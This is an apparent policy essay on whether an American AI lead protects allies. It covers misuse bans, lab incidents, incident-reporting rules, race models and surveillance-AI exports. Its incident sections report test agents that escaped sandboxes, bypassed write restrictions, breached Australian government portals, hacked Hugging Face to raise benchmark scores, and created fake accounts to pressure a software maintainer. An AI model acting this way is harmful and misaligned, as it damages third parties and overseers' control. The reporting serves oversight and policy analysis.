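Anthropic described such a case in November 2025. In mid-September it had noticed suspicious activity on its coding tool, which it traced to a group that it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences, and Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign. It closed accounts as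 it found them, told the affected organisations and brought in the authorities.

The hackers had already broken into a few of their targets by then. Some security researchers also complained that the report left out the technical traces that other organisations need to search their own networks for the same intruders. Without those traces, an allied cyber agency could not use the report to check whether it had been a target.

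On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, The Record reported that month. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which drew little attention.

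The bans protected readers in countries that have no alliance with the United States and had not asked for help. But an American company decides which influence campaigns are worth stopping. OpenAI has acted against more than America's adversaries. In 2024 it banned accounts belonging to Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm. It is less clear whether OpenAI would expose an operation run by the US government, now that the government has shown it can stop an AI laboratory's foreign sales with a letter.

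Any company that hosts a model can ban users, even if the company is far behind the frontier. The American lead provides a further benefit because ambitious attackers want the best model available. As long as the best models are hosted, attackers who use them have to send their plans to a company that can read them. This gives defenders warnings they would not otherwise get.

None of this works for an open-weight model. The developer can't see conversations or close accounts, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A group that loses its account with an American company can switch to a Chinese open model that is only about three months behind, or perhaps somewhat more for hacking. Switching makes almost no difference for writing fake news articles, because models from a year ago were already good enough.

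Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. A state that stole Mythos could use it against America's allies without Anthropic knowing.

Bans are therefore most useful against people who want the newest capabilities and cannot steal them. Bans protect allies from misuse of each new capability for a few months, until an openly released model matches it.

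### Accidents that begin in the laboratory

Developers' own tests have also harmed allies, or nearly done so. Laboratories test agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from other people's computers. In 2026, agents repeatedly got out of these sandboxes or used internet access given for one purpose to do something else.

By late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, Axios reported. Most had caused no known harm, and the total included failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of the runs of one experiment, but the task was impossible to complete without escaping. Companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs, though, so even small percentages can add up to many incidents. OpenAI was concerned enough to pause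 training of its most capable models.

Some of the incidents reached systems in allied countries. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents accessed a wiki that German software developers use. They had permission to read it but not to write to it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They bypassed the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to collect tips for their task.

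On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). It opened public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The portal held private information, but the agents did not reach individual medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). OpenAI's agents also breached New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

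The most serious case OpenAI has acknowledged came in July, when several hundred agents coordinated through a message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to improve their results on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its agents had compromised at least three unnamed organisations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident while testing models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting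 it. Nobody was harmed, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

When the institute later recreated the situation in simulations, Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in cases where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found similar results in other developers' models.

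These accidents complicate the case for sharing models with allied testers, because agents can escape from each additional institute that runs dangerous tests. UK AISI had given its agents internet access and turned off some protections, and it has since rebuilt its test environment. The accidents are a reason to secure laboratories in every country that tests models, starting with those of the American companies.

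These incidents also count against the claim that a lead automatically protects allies from accidents. The newest models make their first mistakes where people build and test them, but an agent with an internet connection can make those mistakes in Australia as easily as in the United States, and Australia could not opt out of that risk. A Chinese lead would not obviously have been safer, since the Chinese technology company Alibaba has had similar incidents. Competition between laboratories may lead developers in both countries to test less carefully.

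### Who told the countries affected

Australia learned of the June breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI had known since about mid-August. It emailed a generic government inbox, and the public learned of the breaches only when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed them on 23 September. OpenAI apologised six days later. It said it had waited because it wanted to give a full account, and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

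The German case was slower still. OpenAI officials knew about the wiki for weeks and kept it secret while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face hack, according to a Reuters account in B.T.'s *Sværm af AI-agenter kaprede tysk hjemmeside i hidtil ukendt hændelse* (2026). On 7 September, three days after the story became public, the European Commission said it had an incident report from the company.

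American institutions also waited to be told about incidents that involved them. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a test model had filed 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. In another test, in July, a model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

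| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the affected body heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| German developers' wiki (OpenAI) | May | Some weeks before September | Not public until 4 September |
| Services Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | Not public | Hugging Face announced the hack itself; OpenAI confirmed its role five days later |
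| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Apparently late September | By 9 October |
| US State Department (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

Anthropic told the State Department about two weeks after finding out, while OpenAI took almost four weeks to tell Australia. This difference is only weak evidence that laboratories treat allies worse than Americans, because the companies were different and the scandal over Australia had made everyone more careful by October. OpenAI was also slow to admit fault to Hugging Face, an American company.

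Most of the delay usually came before anyone at the laboratory had noticed the problem. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Australian breach, and did so only because the Hugging Face hack had led it to review old test runs. A reporting deadline could not have shortened those two months. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff immediately. It also says it now blocks live internet access in these research environments and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead. If these measures work, they will do more to protect the next country affected than a reporting rule would.

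### Reporting duties

When OpenAI's agents entered the Australian portal, no American rule clearly required the company to tell Australia. The federal government had no reporting requirement until 9 October, when the leaders of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional" for companies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints their full statement, which names no penalty and cites no law. The leaders told Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved", which could include foreign ones. But they asked for remediation for "any harmed Americans" and cooperation with federal and state police, and did not mention allied governments.

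*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of its leaders, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. For allies such as Britain and Australia, whether the US government shares those warnings will matter more than how quickly it receives them.

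Some US states have firmer rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an agent reading non-public files in another country would probably not count. New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November 2026. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. All of these reports go to state officials, who have no particular reason to notify a foreign government.

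| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House demand, October 2026 | US government and affected entities | Immediately | None stated |
| California, SB 53 | State emergency services office | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | State officials | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU, AI Act | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

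Allies' laws mostly make the victim responsible for reporting a breach. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal data to report a serious breach, but Services Australia could not report a breach it had not noticed. Narayan's planned changes to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill have the same weakness, because they tighten the reporting rules for companies that run critical infrastructure, when the laboratory whose agent did the damage may be the only one that knows about it.

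After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed a convention that obliges a state to notify others quickly if a nuclear accident on its territory could send radiation across their borders. Nothing comparable exists for AI. OpenAI has promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose AI incidents, and Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. A notification agreement between Washington and its allies would be simpler than either, since it would mainly need a list of people to contact.

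The EU comes closest to having its own reporting requirement. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as damage to health, property, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure. Eighteen thousand unwanted posts on a developers' wiki may not meet this definition, in which case OpenAI's report to the Commission was voluntary.

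The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escapes as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The investigations would test how far the Commission's powers reach. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover the tests involved, because it exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. That exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions". The companies can argue that these were laboratory tests that went wrong, and the Commission can answer that live internet access put the agents in real world conditions.

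If the companies are right, European regulators can supervise models on sale in Europe but not unreleased ones, and an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face hack.

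## Whether a lead makes the leader more careful

Allied regulators have little power over an unreleased American model, so their countries' safety depends largely on how careful its developer is. Supporters of American leadership argue that a lead gives the developer time to be careful. A developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety work and still be first. If that work prevents a disaster, every country benefits, even if the United States shares nothing with its allies.

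### The case for buying time

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes the best case for using a lead this way. He thinks the 2023 calls to slow AI down made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about dangerous systems. Current models can do both, and researchers can study how they go wrong. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend).

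Amodei became more worried for two reasons. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thinks a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This works better for a company in the lead. But Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which brings dangerous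 abilities closer for everyone.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when a lead should make a developer careful. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

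Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The best team always wins, and its safety level is

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

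The formula comes from the second team's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. To overtake, the second team's level of precautions must be more than Δ below the leader's, so its AI would work with a probability just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader cannot raise its precautions above that level without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

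With enmity at 0.5, a leader with a large lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. A leader with a small lead of 0.1 chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. If the leader with the small lead chose 0.5 instead, its rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.25.

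| Lead over the second team | Risk at enmity 0.2 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |

These leads are differences in score, not in months. A team with a lead of 0.4 could give up 0.4 of its score to take precautions and still match a rival that took none. At the highest enmity, the leader gives up its whole lead for safety. When enmity is lower, the leader can take even more precautions, because the rival would rather lose than risk going without them.

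Armstrong and colleagues also studied teams that know less about each other. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A higher μ always lowers the risk, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. If *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*). If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). In both cases, *s* again cannot exceed 1. The next table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1, averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have.

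| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in these cases. The exception is that more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that cannot tell whether it is weak or whether the race is close has no particular reason to gamble.

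AI companies know a lot about each other because they publish test scores and sell their models, so their situation is closest to the version in which everyone's capability is public and safety depends on the gap between the top two teams. In late 2026 the leading American company's nearest rivals are also American. Even if the United States were nine months ahead of China, a company with a domestic competitor two weeks behind it could delay for only about two weeks before the competitor caught up. The companies could use the rest of the national lead for safety only if they agreed to slow down together or a law required it.

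Amodei accepts this. The second step of his plan is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

### When the follower can get lucky

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most capable team is certain to win, so a bigger lead always makes the world safer. In 2022, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modeled a race with a less predictable outcome. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains that their model combines two older kinds. Models of nuclear arms races supplied the trade-off between gaining power and risking catastrophe, and models of patent races supplied uncertainty about who will succeed and an advantage for whoever succeeds first.

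When the outcome of a race is uncertain, a team that is behind can still win with luck, and cutting corners improves its chances. A lead can then allow the leader to take more care while tempting the follower to take less. Allies could be worse off overall if the follower's lack of care caused an accident that affected other countries.

People seem to take more risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so one side's carelessness could spread to the other. Players in an experiment do not face a company's legal or commercial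 risks, but the result is a reason to doubt that a longer American lead would make Chinese developers more careful.

### What Anthropic did with its lead

The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model uses its lead to improve safety because the model includes no other use for a lead. A real company can also use a lead to win customers, raise money or get further ahead, and Anthropic has done all three to some extent.

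Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was in sales. In a post defending the company's record, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it shared them only with its Project Glasswing partners. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

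This is a case of a company giving up part of a lead for safety, although the account comes from its chief executive. Other countries benefited too, because the delay kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals everywhere. But Anthropic delayed only the sale of the models. It kept developing better ones, and by June it had a newer model to release. The safeguards were also mainly against misuse by customers, and would do much less about a model that got out of its developer's control.

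Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft.

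Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of a typical lead over China by his figures, or nearly half by Raschka's estimate of a 93-day lead. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

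Anthropic's formal commitments have moved the other way. Its safety policy used to say it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the change. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level could force a costly pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

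The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, turns the argument from lead time into a rule. If Anthropic has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop waiting earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the safety work is unfinished. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them have strong ones. In other cases it says it would strongly consider pausing, but this is not binding.

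### Using the lead to go faster

A model is "highly capable" under this policy if it crosses a threshold for automated AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for a model to cross it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

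METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's progress. Its staff reviewed employee surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

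METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the tests, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the findings as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year if the trend continues.

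On 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself. The next day, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. But Anthropic may have recognised the change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in mid-July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

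Meeting the threshold probably does not trigger Anthropic's promise to delay. Anthropic expects to build highly capable models, but it would also need clear evidence that no competitor will build them soon. It can hardly have that evidence if American companies are only a few months apart.

Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to keep accelerating. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the company's filing for a stock market listing that automating research was the core of its business plan and that it would not slow down unless its rivals did. The six-week delay announced a month later counts against the claim that it would not slow down first. The claim about its business plan is harder to dispute, and a 14-day wait barely changes it.

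Faster AI progress makes each month of lead less useful for safety. If models improve twice as fast and safety research does not, safety researchers have half as long to deal with each new ability. AI can help them too, but METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and judging whether a model can be trusted is rarely that kind of task.

A lead also gives a company reasons to hide what it knows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions may be sensible, but they leave an allied government unable to check how close Anthropic is to AI that improves itself.

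### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2025 that US-associated actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

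*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer version of this critique. According to the critique, a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and AI development in China differs from that description in important ways. The existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies. Many people who warn about China also stand to gain from investment and looser rules.

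Officials who believe the United States and China are in a race may create one by acting on that belief. The United States hurries because it thinks China is hurrying, and Chinese leaders see this and respond. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a related argument in American politics, that safety checks make the country vulnerable because they slow it down. People who argue this way want the lead but are unwilling to give up any of it to be more careful, which removes the benefit that was supposed to protect everyone.

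Developers reply that rivals would advance anyway, and there is good evidence for this. In October 2026 Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class. Chinese companies can shorten an American lead just by improving their products, even if they are not aiming for superintelligence.

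Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different parts of the race model. The reply is about the size of the lead, which depends on how fast rivals improve, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique is about enmity, which depends partly on what each side believes about the other. In the worked case with the large lead, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 60 percent, although neither team has become more capable.

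The evidence on Chinese aims is mixed. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that leading Chinese scientists had publicly discussed AI that copies or modifies itself, and systems that would harm people to survive. These worries closely resemble Amodei's. But Chinese safety standards also covered political content, and some of what Beijing calls safety is censorship. By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence, which weakens the claim that only Americans are interested in it.

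Scientists' statements are also poor evidence of how carefully companies test their models. Alibaba's accidents with AI agents suggest that Chinese laboratories have some of the same problems as American ones, but not that they are more reckless. An American lead protects allies through greater caution only if American developers are more careful in the lead than Chinese developers would have been, and this evidence does not establish that.

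Washington and Beijing have at least begun to talk, and in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes those steps in a footnote. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. The hotline could reduce hostility, but Beijing may see the controls as proof that Washington wants to win.

### What a few months can buy

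Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, but says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Even if American companies agreed to spend the whole lead on safety, they would fall short of two years and probably of one. They would need Chinese cooperation or a longer lead to make up the difference.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without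 losing.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If solving it takes another year or two of good research, a lead of several months provides much of that time, and allies have reason to help the United States keep it. If it takes a decade, the lead makes little difference, and allies would do better to press both countries for an agreement.

A few months can still be enough to finish work with a clear endpoint. Anthropic took four months to finish safeguards against hacking and has set aside six weeks, partly to protect its model's parameters. A short delay like this can reduce the risk of theft, which could wipe out the lead overnight.

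According to Lotz, Amodei said Anthropic would postpone training again if necessary. January will be a fair test of that promise if the work is unfinished and a competitor has just released a better model.

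## Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom

An American lead in AI can limit digital authoritarianism only if it changes what police forces abroad buy. Records of past sales are the best evidence of whether a leading country has that influence.

Surveillance AI identifies or tracks people, above all through facial recognition for police and security services. Companies often sell it as part of a "safe city" or "smart city" system. In these systems, cameras send video to a command centre, where software compares faces and licence plates with criminal records and other government databases.

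### Early counts

In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published the AI Global Surveillance Index, the first widely used count of governments using AI surveillance. He found at least 75 among the 176 countries he covered. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, so he could offer only a snapshot. He also did not try to separate ordinary policing from repression, and many of the governments were democracies.

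Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, counted only complete policing platforms, excluding cities that had merely bought Chinese cameras, and still found Chinese systems in at least 80 countries by the end of 2019. Huawei, the largest supplier, claimed more than 700 cities in over 100 countries. Greitens thought the true figures were probably between the company's marketing claims and researchers' counts.

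Chinese surveillance AI had spread widely. But China exports large amounts of many goods, so we cannot tell from the number of buyers whether surveillance AI is unusual among its exports.

### A record of 1,636 sales

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, records individual sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. They last revised the paper in April 2025.

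The economists started with the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography. A program downloaded each source and picked out the seller, the buyer and the year, and a research assistant then found that only 313 described a real sale. Next, they searched the websites and press coverage of every company in Feldstein's report, which raised the count to 1,377. Feldstein had been looking for surveillance states, so his list of companies might have been skewed. They therefore repeated the search for the 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. They ended up with 1,636 deals between 36 selling and 136 buying countries, and used the 1,488 deals among the 100 largest economies for most of their analysis.

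The data depend on companies' announcements, so secret contracts are missing, and American firms may be less willing than Chinese ones to disclose embarrassing customers. Some American firms do announce such sales, though, including one to Kuwait, and China still stood out when the economists excluded American exports from the comparison. They knew the price of only about 5 percent of the deals, so a small contract usually counts as much as a huge one. They also included sales to private companies, because these often work as government contractors.

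### China's advantage as an exporter

Chinese companies made 238 of the 1,488 deals, selling to 83 countries, and American companies made 211, selling to 57. Companies from other countries, including American allies, made the remaining 70 percent. Germany ranked second in smart-city systems, with 124 deals to China's 158.

Beraja and colleagues then compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of traded goods they linked to other frontier technologies, such as robotics, drones and genomics. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one had sold the other anything in each category, adjusting for the size of both economies and the distance between them. China was about as likely as other countries to export these other goods. Its advantage over other countries in the likelihood of exporting was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for those goods.

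The comparison is rough because customs statistics have no category for AI, so the economists had to compare company announcements with customs records. Some of the 16 categories, such as steam turbines, also have little to do with frontier technology. Still, China's advantage in surveillance AI was far larger than in any of the other goods. The United States had the second-largest advantage, more than 10 points smaller than China's.

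### Sales to autocracies and weak democracies

The economists classified buyers by their Polity scores, which rate political systems from −10 to 10. They called countries with a score of 7 or more mature democracies and put all the others in one group, "autocracies and weak democracies". This broad group includes both Saudi Arabia and countries with flawed but competitive elections.

| Average number of deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
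|---|---|---|
| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| China's share | 9% | 26% |
| America's share | 13% | 9% |

Mature democracies, probably because they are richer, bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies. China had a much larger share of the market in those less democratic countries, but even there, companies from other countries won about three-quarters of the deals. Without Chinese sellers, these governments would still have had many other suppliers.

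The economists also found that, compared with its exports of other frontier technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. But surveillance AI was the only technology in which China's exports leaned this way, and no other country's surveillance exports leaned as far. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the pattern. Few of the 167 other buyer characteristics the economists tested, such as workforce size, made as much difference as the buyer's political system.

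### Purchases in years of unrest

Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China during domestic unrest. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with a database that draws on news reports from around the world. When unrest in one of these countries rose by one standard deviation, its chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise before the unrest and were not clearly higher in the two years after it. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did imports of other frontier technologies.

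The timing suggests that unrest leads governments to buy surveillance AI. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, while Chinese investment in construction did not. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises simply because Beijing pays more attention to unstable countries. But the measure of unrest is loose, because it includes demands, threats and expressions of disapproval along with protests and violence.

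Elections got worse in many of the same countries. The economists compared an index of how fair and peaceful elections were around 2006 and around 2020 in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. The index fell more in countries that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. One standard deviation more in purchases was associated with a fall of 0.56, a large fall given that the typical difference between countries is about 0.7.

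### What the data show about American sales

The 2023 version made American companies look better than the 2025 version does. Beraja and colleagues wrote in the 2023 abstract that the bias towards autocracies and weak democracies "is not observed in AI imports from the US". The 2025 abstract leaves out that sentence and says only that these countries are more likely to import surveillance AI, and more likely to get it from China.

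Both versions give the same estimate of the American tilt, −1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. That means American firms did not favour autocracies and weak democracies, but they still sold to them. In July 2023, Beraja and colleagues reported that such governments accounted for 44 percent of Chinese deals and 24 percent of American deals, or about 50 American sales. The paper's per-country averages imply a Chinese share closer to 60 percent, so these percentages are approximate.

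The body of the 2025 version contains results less favorable to American sellers. The next table compares them with the Chinese results and gives 95 percent margins of error, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Test | Chinese sales | American sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies, 2008–2021 | +22 points (±20) | −2 points (±15) |
| The same tilt in deals up to 2017 | +17 points (±19) | −23 points (±20) |
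| Change in election quality with more purchases during unrest | −0.56 (±0.41) | −0.67 (±0.71) |

Elections declined about as much in autocracies and weak democracies that had bought American surveillance AI during unrest as in those that had bought Chinese surveillance AI. The estimate for American sales is less certain because there were fewer of them. When the economists adjusted for trade, income, total unrest and total AI imports, the two estimates were almost identical, at −0.54 for American sales and −0.53 for Chinese ones. They concluded that governments seeking more control can buy from several countries but mostly buy from China. In 2023 they wrote that such governments "turn specifically to" Chinese technology, but the 2025 version of the paper leaves out "specifically".

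Beraja and colleagues found no clear increase in American sales to countries in years of unrest. This is also weaker evidence in America's favour than it first appears, because every estimate for the year of unrest was positive and too imprecise to rule out a real increase.

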